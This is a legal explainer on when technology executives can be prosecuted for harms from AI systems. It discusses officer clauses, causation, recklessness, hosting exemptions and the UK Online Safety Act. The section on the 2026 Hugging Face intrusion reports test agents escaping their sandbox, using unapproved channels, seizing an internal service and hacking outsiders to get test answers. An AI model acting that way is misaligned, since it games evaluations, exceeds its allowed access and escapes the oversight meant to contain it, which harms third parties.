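# Personal criminal liability of technology executives for harms caused by their AI systems

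## What it means to hold an executive criminally liable

Individual criminal liability means that a person, rather than their company, can be prosecuted and punished, including with prison. In the technology industry, the question is when a founder, chief executive or other manager is criminally responsible for harm caused by an AI system or online platform under their control. The relevant rules are spread across criminal codes, company law, product bans and statutes on online services, and most of them are older than these systems.

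In 2026, events in France, Britain and the United States drew attention to executives' criminal liability for AI harms. In May, the Paris public prosecutor asked investigating judges to place Elon Musk under formal investigation, in a case that includes sexual deepfakes from Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI (Reuters, 2026, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*). Formal investigation means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it is not a conviction. Musk has called the French inquiry politically motivated. In late August, Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, was still calling for the step in a forthcoming book, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). In Britain, Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, which makes it easier to convict companies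 of their managers' crimes. In the United States, autonomous agents from OpenAI hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). ChatGPT also hacked the websites of two federal agencies without OpenAI's knowledge, according to the economist Dean Baker (2026) in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*. By October, US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) was writing, "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law".

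### Damages, fines and punishment

The same harm can lead to a civil claim, an administrative fine and a criminal charge. The table shows how these differ in the United Kingdom. The distinctions vary slightly in other countries.

| | Civil damages | Administrative fine | Criminal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | The injured person | A regulator | Usually a public prosecutor |
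| Who pays | Usually the company, to the injured person | Usually the company, to the state | Whoever the court convicts: a company pays a fine, a person may go to prison |
| Standard of proof | Balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | Usually the same, with the regulator deciding first | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Can someone else cover a director's share? | Largely yes | The company may not | The company may not, and nobody can take over a prison term |

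The last row matters most for executives. The explanatory note to *Section 234* of the Companies Act 2006 confirms that when an outsider sues a director, the company may cover both the legal costs and the cost of an adverse judgment, so a director can lose such a case and pay nothing. The company can insure itself against this expense. *Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Directors Liability*, a work on directors' insurance, describes the usual product as "company reimbursement cover" and notes that firms offer such protection partly to help recruit directors. However, a company may not reimburse a director for a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty, or the costs of defending a prosecution that ends in conviction. English courts also generally refuse to enforce insurance against the penalty for a person's own deliberate crime.

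A conviction can also end a career. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper*, which followed a public consultation in 2021, explains that a court can ban a person from acting as a company director for up to fifteen years after a serious offence connected with the company's management. (The Law Commission is the body that reviews the law of England and Wales.)

These categories overlap slightly. An administrative penalty can fall on an individual. Mondaq's *online safety regime extended by childrens wellbeing and schools act* reports that platforms must now appoint a content manager to deal with unlawful weapons content, and the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list civil penalties for content managers alongside those for the service itself. A fine on the company, which is the quicker remedy, can also rule out prosecuting an individual.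 Under section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, once Ofcom, the British regulator of online services, has fined a company for failing to answer a demand for information, nobody can prosecute the senior manager who failed to prevent that failure.

### Two rules that run in opposite directions

A company is a legal person and can commit crimes. British courts recorded more than 5,000 convictions of companies and similar bodies in the year to September 2020, according to the Law Commission's summary paper, *Corporate Criminal Liability*. Courts can generally only fine them. Many crimes require a mental element, a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. This requirement is difficult to apply to a company because it has no mind of its own.

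Attribution solves that problem by treating a person's crime as the company's crime. For decades after the House of Lords decided *Tesco v Nattrass* in 1971, English prosecutors normally had to prove that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a board member, had the guilty state of mind. In a case against Barclays, the courts read this so strictly that even a managing director and a finance director acting together might not qualify if they lacked authority for the conduct. American law is much broader. Any employee's crime can be attributed to the company if the employee committed it in the course of the job and meant to benefit the firm.

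Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, moves British law somewhat closer to American law. When a senior manager commits any offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation also commits the offence. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities should be run, or in running them.

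Officer liability applies when a company has committed an offence. It makes a director or manager guilty as well if they consented to the offence, connived at it or, under some statutes, let it happen through neglect. The Law Commission found the phrase "consent or connivance" in 1,456 pieces of legislation, and all thirty it sampled used it to impose this kind of liability.

Suppose the head of sales at an AI company lies to a hospital about what a diagnostic system can do, to win the contract. The head of sales is guilty of fraud under ordinary law. If the head of sales is also a senior manager, attribution makes the company guilty as well. If the chief executive knew of the lie and let it stand, the chief executive is guilty too, because section 12 of the Fraud Act 2006 is an officer clause covering consent and connivance. A chief executive who failed to notice the lie is not guilty, because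 the clause does not cover neglect.

Commentary on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 often confuses an organisation's liability for its managers' crimes with the managers' own liability. The law firm TLT titled its note *Crime and Policing Act 2026: Expansion of senior manager criminal liability*, although the text describes organisations answering for what their managers do. Wilson Browne's *Corporate Crime and Senior Manager Liability* warns of "a direct personal and organisational risk for senior managers". Section 250 creates no direct personal risk, because the manager whose crime triggers it was already guilty. It probably creates an indirect one, because it makes the company's offence easier to prove, and a colleague who looked away is then easier to prosecute. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Law Commission that officer clauses saw limited use because prosecutors first had to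 prove the company's offence, and Cronin, a legal scholar, makes the same point about crimes that require a mental element.

How much an officer must have known depends on which word the statute uses. Consent requires only that the director knew what was going on, not that it was illegal. Connivance means turning a blind eye. Neglect requires no knowledge, only that something should have prompted the director to ask questions and that the director took no steps. The rail company Railtrack and its directors were prosecuted after four passengers died in the Hatfield crash. The trial judge treated neglect as a form of deliberate blindness and told the jury to acquit the directors, but the Court of Appeal later held, in another case, that this reading was wrong. Even under the broader reading, directors may properly leave matters to colleagues, and as Cronin notes, the prosecutor must show that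 the neglect caused the company's offence.

The Law Commission thought these clauses worth keeping because they fill a gap in the ordinary law of accomplices. An accomplice must assist or encourage the crime, and a director who silently lets an employee's crime continue may do neither if the employee doesn't know that the director is aware of it. But the commissioners objected to convicting a director of an offence through neglect when anyone else would need intent or knowledge to be guilty of it. A director convicted this way can receive the maximum sentence for another person's crime without having had that intent or knowledge.

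### Who may be exposed

Owning shares does not make a founder an officer, so a founder's exposure depends on what they do in the company. A founder who sits on the board, or acts as though they did, falls within the officer clauses. The chief executive is the most obvious defendant. If the charge is based on neglect, a court may infer that the managing director was responsible for the neglected duty, though the managing director can try to rebut that inference.

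A safety lead's position is less certain. In *R v Boal* the Court of Appeal held that the deputy manager of a bookshop was not a "manager" for these purposes, because running the shop day to day gave him no role in governing the company. By that reasoning, a safety lead who only advises is probably not an officer, while one with the power to block a product's release might be. Engineers will seldom count as officers and are liable mainly for crimes they personally commit or knowingly assist.

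The law also requires some companies to designate an officer, such as the content manager or the senior manager whom a platform must name when Ofcom demands information. Their appointment exposes these people to criminal liability, and they may have less say over the product than anyone else mentioned here.

### Five legal routes

A prosecutor may charge an executive with disobeying a regulator. RPC's *5 Online Safety Act common misconceptions* explains that, under the Act, executives can face criminal liability over a failure to protect children only after Ofcom has investigated and issued a confirmation decision. This is a final finding that the service broke its duties, and it sets out the steps the service must take. The crime is disobeying that decision, so the original harm alone is not enough to make an executive liable.

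Complicity means knowingly helping or encouraging another person's crime. On a platform or chatbot, that person is usually a user, and the prosecutor has to connect the executive with what the user did. The Grok investigation in Paris is based on complicity. Many countries also have a hosting exemption, which shields an online service from liability for users' posts, usually until it knows of the illegal content.

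Legislators can also ban the product itself. The Crime and Policing Act criminalises "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, as MLex reported in *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Act also makes it an offence to develop or make available AI chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Prosecutors have less need to trace what any particular user did when supplying the tool is itself a crime.

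In the United States, an executive can be guilty of some public-welfare offences without having known of the violation, if their position gave them the power to prevent it. Courts developed this rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, in cases about food and drugs.

Finally, an executive may lie to investors, customers or a regulator about a known risk. The false statement is then the offence, so a prosecution may be possible even if the danger never materialises. Financial prosecutors have long brought similar cases against executives for misstating a company's revenue.

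### The dispute over personal liability

Supporters of personal liability argue that corporate fines are weak because shareholders bear the cost, the managers responsible may keep their pay, and a large company can budget for the penalty in advance. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls such penalties "just another line item" for companies whose leaders personally stand to make billions. Tsetis, who co-founded a supplements company and invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues from experience that personal liability makes managers worry about risks a testing checklist misses. The proposal would cover only leaders who know of a serious risk and release the system anyway, who ignore or underfund their safety teams, or who hide problems. It leaves open whether the sanction should be civil or criminal. Baker, in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face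 the Consequences* (2026), goes further and calls for jail, arguing that existing criminal law is the simplest tool available and that state prosecutors can use it without waiting for a federal government Baker does not trust to regulate.

Opponents reply that the punishment may fall on whoever is easiest to prosecute. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, points out that one AI agent may split a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. A prosecutor who cannot find the person at fault may charge a senior executive instead. The Fraud Lawyers Association told the Law Commission that directors of small firms are more attractive targets because their companies' guilt is easier to prove. GC100, a group representing the senior lawyers of large British companies, argued in the same consultation that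 fear for their reputations and existing personal liability already make directors careful, and that more liability could drive away the people companies most need.

Both sides expect the fear of prosecution to change executives' behaviour, but they disagree about how. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would adopt stronger safeguards if they faced prosecution for their systems' crimes. Tsetis thinks they would, because leaders who are personally at risk make sure they hear about problems early, instead of the problems "getting smoothed over on the way up". But where an offence depends on what the executive knew, a written warning is also evidence against the executive who received it, so one who fears prosecution may prefer that nobody write it.

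## What a prosecutor must prove when the harm comes from an AI system

To convict an executive, a prosecutor must usually prove a guilty state of mind and an act, or a failure to act when the law imposed a duty. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that societies mostly reserve punishment for deliberate wrongdoing because the penalties are so severe. Where the crime requires a particular result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the executive's conduct caused it. The prosecutor must prove all of this about the executive personally, not just that somebody in the company behaved badly.

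Suppose an AI company's safety team tests a new image tool before launch and finds that in 3% of attempts it turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. A vice-president reads the result and approves the launch. Within weeks, users have made such images of thousands of people. In England, making or sharing such an image of an adult without consent is a crime, so many of the users are guilty, but it is much less clear whether the vice-president is guilty too.

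### The act

When a crime consists of making an image or a statement and an AI system produced it, a prosecutor may find no person who made it. The prosecutor must then build the case on an earlier decision, such as switching off a filter or approving the release. Approving a release is an act, but it is only indirectly connected to the harm. Farrar describes a similar problem with MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, although no city employee had written that advice.

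Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a case in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents cannot be defendants, because the law treats them as property. The user and the developer are also hard to hold liable, because the user asked for something lawful and the developer sold a general-purpose tool. The example comes from civil copyright law, but a criminal case would be harder because the prosecutor must also prove a guilty mind.

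A failure to act is harder to charge. English law generally punishes it only where the defendant had a duty to act, which can arise from having created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally started the fire and then did nothing about it. A prosecutor could argue that a vice-president who launched an AI tool, learns that users are causing harm with it, and leaves it online is in a similar position. An executive who joined the company after the launch did not create the danger, so the prosecutor would probably have to rely on a duty imposed by statute.

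### Whose act caused the harm

These particular images would not exist without the launch, and the fact that users might have found another tool hardly helps the vice-president. The larger obstacle for the prosecutor is that the users chose to make the images. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that an informed adult's free decision to act normally breaks the chain of causation. By that reasoning, the users caused the images, even though the vice-president could foresee that they would make them.

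Statutes can change this. In the *Empress Car* case (1998), an unknown person opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank and polluted a river. The Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because such interference is an ordinary fact of life. In *Kennedy*, they limited this reasoning to its context, an offence that required no guilty mind.

A model is not a person and cannot make a free choice in the sense that mattered in *Kennedy*, so its output should not break the chain of causation unless nobody could have foreseen it. If the tool undressed someone when the user had only asked for a new background, causation would be easier to prove, because no human decision would come between the launch and the harm.

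Prosecutors may also prefer a defendant closer to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. Mukherjee and Chang cite the decision to argue that blame can fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had over the system. Their warning is fair, although the driver in this case was employed to watch the road.

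### What the vice-president knew

The vice-president knows from the test how often attempts succeed, but doesn't know that any particular person will become a victim. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of producing an image, someone who tries 23 times has about an even chance of getting at least one, and someone who tries 100 times has a 95% chance. A million attempts would produce about 30,000 images. The real figure could be higher, since users share the prompts that work, or lower if the testers were unusually skilled at getting the tool to produce these images.

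English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if the defendant knew it was virtually certain, and at this scale some abuse is virtually certain. However, the users commit the crime, and the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing it is only evidence of that intent. The vice-president probably wanted people to use the tool for other things.

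A less familiar English offence, under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, fits better. A person commits it by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing both that someone will commit the crime and that the act will help. Having acted reasonably in the circumstances is a defence. As written, the section may be the vice-president's most serious exposure under England's general criminal law, although Parliament is unlikely to have had product launches in mind when it passed it.

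American accomplice law is more protective. Just Security compares two federal prosecutions to show what counts as purposeful help. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as everyone else. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. An executive who releases a general-purpose image tool looks more like FedEx, unless they advertise it for undressing people or tune it to do so more reliably, which looks closer to what Backpage did.

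Recklessness better describes what the vice-president did. In England, a defendant is reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, requires conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. The 3% result is strong evidence that the vice-president was aware of the risk. The argument would then be about whether the risk was justified: whether the company had a workable filter, what it would have lost by waiting, and whether the vice-president honestly believed that engineers had fixed the problem.

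Product makers are rarely convicted on this basis. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, arguing that executives knew of the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. A Just Security guide compares that case with *People v Knoller*, a Californian case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other dogs or were out of control, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder, among other charges. The guide concludes that a developer could face charges after receiving repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and refusing to adopt feasible safeguards, though it rates the current risk to developers as low.

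By that standard, a single test before launch is weak evidence. A month of complaints after launch is much stronger, and the case against the vice-president gets stronger each week the tool stays online.

In many companies, no single person knows enough about an AI system's risks for a prosecutor to prove knowledge. A tester may know the failure rate and a product manager may know how many people will use the tool, while the executive sees a summary saying it is ready. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeal court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. No equivalent rule lets a prosecutor add colleagues' knowledge to an individual executive's. Deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it, but American courts require that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took steps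 to avoid learning it.

Failing to look for a risk may even help the defence. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes, which showed signs of a condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction for gross negligence manslaughter because foreseeability depended on what a reasonable person would have known at the time, without the information a proper examination would have revealed. An executive who never read a safety report could make the same argument about the risks it described.

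### A chatbot that encourages a suicide or an attack

Words alone can make a person guilty of homicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text and phone, to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. If a chatbot produces the same words, no person has written them, and the company's executives almost certainly never saw them.

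The English offence of encouraging suicide requires an act intended to encourage suicide or an attempt at it. A chief executive who released a companion chatbot to make money did not intend that, even if the product was carelessly made. Gross negligence manslaughter does not require intent, but the prosecutor must prove that the executive owed a duty of care to the person who died and that there was an obvious and serious risk of death. Causation is also in dispute, though less so than with the image tool, because a child or a seriously ill person may not be making the free and informed choice that broke the chain of causation in *Kennedy*.

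Civil claimants can avoid proving much of what a prosecutor must. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and its two founders in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, she argued, among other things, that the company's chatbot was a defective product. A product claim depends largely on the design and its dangers, so she did not have to show that anyone meant to harm her son.

When a chatbot user attacks another person, the attacker can stand trial. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot on the Replika app had responded approvingly to his plans. A court sentenced him to nine years. To convict an executive as well, the prosecutor would need evidence that the executive meant to assist such attacks or, under section 45, believed that one would happen. Knowing in general that chatbots sometimes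 flatter dangerous users would not be enough. A warning about a particular user might be enough if it reached someone who could act on it. Companies that scan conversations for threats are more likely to have such a warning on file.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 had no guilty user. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately left off some of the safeguards it uses in public products (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment was meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. By then the company had gone to the police, but it did not know whose system was responsible.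 OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

The AI intrusion into Hugging Face would have been an ordinary computer crime if a person had carried it out deliberately. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which apparently no human had. The Act also makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised. The law firm sees a possible gap in British law for someone who recklessly releases a system that then does the hacking.

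American lawyers have been more willing to find a crime. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to outside networks could amount to recklessness under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the provision they rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access. *AI Gone Rogue* also cites the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread further than he expected and disabled computers across the United States. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and OpenAI says nobody at the company intended such access.

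If a court did accept recklessness as the test, much would depend on who at OpenAI knew what. The company's own chronology is useful here:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unapproved channel, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop.
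- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company took it offline, added protections and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI adds in the same technical report that the significance of the agents' communications was "not apparent" at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. If that is right, the people with the power to cancel the programme knew less than junior staff did, which would make it hard to prove recklessness against a senior executive.

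But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn about security. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Unlike the technical report, such an email shows that a named executive was warned. The emails would be stronger evidence if the employees had predicted that models would escape and attack outsiders, rather than complaining that security was poor in general.

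Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he said a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That standard is too strict, since awareness of a substantial risk is normally enough for recklessness and near-certainty is closer to knowledge. But Calo is surely right that foresight will be easier to prove next time. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models broke into real systems during testing (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026), so an executive who approves a similar test now cannot plausibly call the danger unimaginable.

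The official response up to September was mostly outside the criminal courts. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law. A lawsuit claims that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the claim meritless. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, called the leadership's decisions "reckless" and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

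### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers had asked Hawley's question long before. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it would be unfair to blame either, and the machine cannot take the blame itself. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

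Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, offered three models for dealing with such cases:

- **Perpetration via another.** The AI is an instrument, much like a child whom an adult sends to steal. The person who uses it to commit the crime is guilty. This describes a user who asks for a fake nude, but describes the vice-president only if the vice-president wanted such images made.
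- **Natural and probable consequence.** The developer did not want the crime but should have foreseen it. This comes closer to the vice-president's case. However, it is really an argument from negligence, and many crimes, including most computer crimes, require more than that.
- **Direct liability.** The AI system is itself guilty if it satisfies every element of the offence, just as a company can be.

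*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019), a lengthy examination of direct liability, begins with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which software with a weekly bitcoin allowance bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport online. Swiss police seized the software and its purchases. The people behind the project could plausibly have faced charges. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program built to buy supplies for student rooms that learns, unforeseeably, to buy drugs. They use "Hard AI Crimes" for cases like this, in which a machine does something criminal and no identifiable person is culpable.

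They oppose punishing the AI in such cases, though they think it would be coherent. The law already convicts companies, which have no minds either, and convicting an AI might deter developers and express condemnation. But the punishment could also harm innocent people connected with the system, and treating software as a subject of criminal law might lead to claims that it has rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

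In prosecutions of executives, the responsibility gap is smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. A prosecutor must show that the vice-president knew of a serious risk at release and took it without good reason, but not that the vice-president predicted each image. Unpredictability is therefore a poor excuse, as it was for Knoller, who could not predict which neighbour her dogs would attack, or when. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, whose work on self-driving cars the NALSAR Tech Law Forum cites, argue that launching a system one knows to be unpredictable itself calls for care.

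This reply fails when the harm was unforeseeable, or when nobody with authority knew of the risk. It also assumes that a suitable offence exists, because recklessness is a state of mind and is a crime only when combined with an act that a statute or common-law rule prohibits. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly put someone at risk of death or serious physical injury, but a fake nude does not create that risk. England has no general offence of recklessly releasing a harmful product. The problem in the image-tool case is therefore that a person who may well be blameworthy has not clearly committed a crime, and legislators can fix that without deciding whether machines can be guilty.

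Some proposals would lower the burden of proof. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine a system's goals, its capacity to predict consequences and its safety design as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care, and then trace these back to the people who shaped them. Safety design is useful evidence because people chose it. The system's goals are weaker evidence of what an executive intended. In the July incident, for example, the agents were trying to pass a test. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, written after that incident, goes further and proposes treating an AI's acts and intent as those of the company running it, including in criminal law. A court could then convict the company without proof of human fault. Its directors would still not be liable under most officer clauses unless they had consented or connived.

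### When a hosting exemption applies

An executive may have a defence if the illegal material came from users, even when the prosecutor has strong evidence on every element. In the European Union, Articles 4 to 6 of the Digital Services Act protect online intermediaries. Article 4 covers services that merely transmit data, such as internet access providers, and Article 5 covers temporary copies made to speed up transmission. Under Article 6, which matters most to platforms, a host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge of the illegal content, or if it removes the content promptly after learning of it. In a claim for damages, but not in a criminal case, a host can also lose this protection by knowing facts that make the illegality obvious. The text protects "the service provider", which leaves some room for argument about whether it covers a manager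 charged personally.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act provides that an online service is not to be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from someone else. A platform can know about a defamatory post, leave it up and remain immune. Section 230 also blocks state criminal charges that are inconsistent with it, but it has no effect on federal criminal law. In 2016 a California judge dismissed the state's pimping charges against executives of the website Backpage because of section 230. Federal prosecutors indicted Backpage executives two years later. Baker hopes that state prosecutors can act where the federal government will not, but section 230 makes this less likely for platforms that carry users' posts.

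The liability protections in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act and Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act may not cover an AI system's own output. Article 6 covers information that a user provides, and the Digital Services Act's recitals exclude information that comes from the service itself. Section 230 protects a service only against liability for another party's information, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider. A company whose model generates a chatbot's answer may therefore count as the provider of that answer. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect such AI-generated content.

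The company can reply that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that the tool only carried it out, as a word processor does. This argument is more convincing for a simple editing program than for a model that invents a body the photograph does not show. A platform that both generates and hosts images could be protected for storing the copy a user posts, until it knows about it, but not for making the image.

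### Two early tests of what executives knew

Prosecutors in Germany and Italy charged executives over users' content long before generative AI. Trial courts in both countries convicted executives, but appeals courts overturned every conviction.

Felix Somm ran the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an American online service. In late 1995 the Munich authorities gave the subsidiary a list of 282 online discussion groups suspected of carrying illegal pornography. The American parent blocked them, then restored most of them some weeks later and offered customers filtering software. Prosecutors charged Somm over child abuse images and other illegal pornography that remained accessible. After hearing expert evidence at trial that he had no practical means of blocking the material, they asked for an acquittal. The Munich local court convicted him anyway in May 1998, treating him as a joint offender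 with the parent company, and imposed a two-year suspended sentence. A higher court acquitted him in November 1999. Somm had known about the problem, but the servers were in the United States and the parent company controlled them.

The Google Video case was more directly about what the executives knew. In September 2006 a user uploaded a video of teenagers in Turin bullying a disabled schoolboy, and it stayed online for about two months. Milan prosecutors charged four Google executives with defamation and unlawful processing of the boy's personal data. None of them had filmed or uploaded the video or, as far as the evidence showed, seen it. In February 2010 a judge acquitted all four of defamation but convicted David Drummond, George De Los Reyes and Peter Fleischer of the data offence, giving each a six-month suspended sentence. The Milan appeal court acquitted them in December 2012. Italy's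 highest court upheld the acquittals a year later, holding that the user who uploaded the video was responsible for the data in it and that a host had no general duty to check videos in advance.

The vice-president could not easily use either defence. Unlike Somm, who lacked control, the vice-president could have delayed the launch. The vice-president had also read a test result describing this very abuse, while the Google executives knew nothing of the video when it was online. The rule that a host need not check its users' uploads would not help if a court treated the images as the company's own output.

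## Disobeying a regulator: the UK Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and to protect children from some content that is legal but harmful. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company that breaches these duties, but the breach is not itself a crime. The company commits a crime if Ofcom orders it to fix the breach and it does not. An executive may therefore be guilty of ignoring an order about illegal material without ever having seen that material.

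This removes most of the prosecutor's difficulties in the image-tool case. They do not have to prove who made an image, that the launch caused it, or what the vice-president foresaw. But the offence does not cover harm done before the order.

### From investigation to offence

The Act mainly covers services on which people share content with one another, such as social media and forums, and search engines, as Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, explains in a briefing for MPs. It also covers sites that publish their own pornography. A case that ends in a prosecution would go through five stages:

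1. Ofcom investigates and can demand information. Lying in reply is a separate offence.
2. If Ofcom has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the company has broken a duty, section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows it to issue a provisional notice of contravention. The company can then dispute the findings.
3. If Ofcom is still satisfied that the company broke the duty, it issues a confirmation decision. The decision can fine the company, order it to take particular steps by a deadline, or both. The company can appeal to a tribunal.
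4. The company commits an offence if it fails to take certain kinds of steps and has no reasonable excuse.
5. An officer of the company is guilty as well if they consented to the failure, connived at it or let it happen through neglect.

The fourth stage comes from section 138 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A "person" who receives a confirmation decision commits a crime if they fail, "without reasonable excuse", to comply with a requirement in it to take steps. A decision that only fines a company for past conduct contains no such requirement, so a company that refuses to pay owes a debt but has not committed this offence.

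The order must also concern one of a few subjects:

| Subject of the order | Duty the company broke | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| Content harmful to children on user-to-user services | Keeping all children away from the worst material, such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, and protecting those at risk from other harmful content | Section 138(1) |
| Pornography that a site publishes itself | Using effective age checks and keeping a written record of them | Section 138(1) |
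| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | The duties on illegal content, so far as they concern this material | Section 138(3) |
| Intimate images shared without consent | The duties on illegal content, so far as they concern these images, including the 48-hour duty described below | Section 138(3A), in force since 29 June 2026 |

The list leaves out much of what Ofcom regulates. In October 2026 Ofcom said it was still concerned about how X, Elon Musk's social network, handles illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). If Ofcom ordered changes and X ignored the order, Ofcom could fine it or ask a court to restrict access to the site. X would commit an offence under section 138 only if the order concerned one of the subjects in the table.

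The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Magistrates' courts can also hear the charge, but their maximum prison sentence is shorter.

The Act does not define a reasonable excuse. A company that made serious efforts but could not build the required system by the deadline would have a plausible one. A company that disobeyed only because it thought Ofcom was wrong probably would not, because it could have appealed. In *R v Charles* (2009), which concerned an anti-social behaviour order, the Court of Appeal held that once a defendant produces some evidence of a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. Section 201 of the Act sets out the same rule for certain other defences, and a court would probably apply it here too.

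### How an executive becomes liable

The "person" in section 138 is whoever receives Ofcom's decision. This is normally a company, because "person" in a British statute usually includes companies. An individual who runs a website without a company could receive the decision and commit the offence directly.

An executive normally becomes liable through section 202 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which makes an officer guilty alongside the company if the officer consented to the offence or connived at it, or if the offence is "attributable to any neglect on the part of an officer". The officer faces the same maximum sentence as anyone else convicted of the offence. An officer is a "director, manager, associate, secretary or other similar officer", or someone who acts as though they held such a post.

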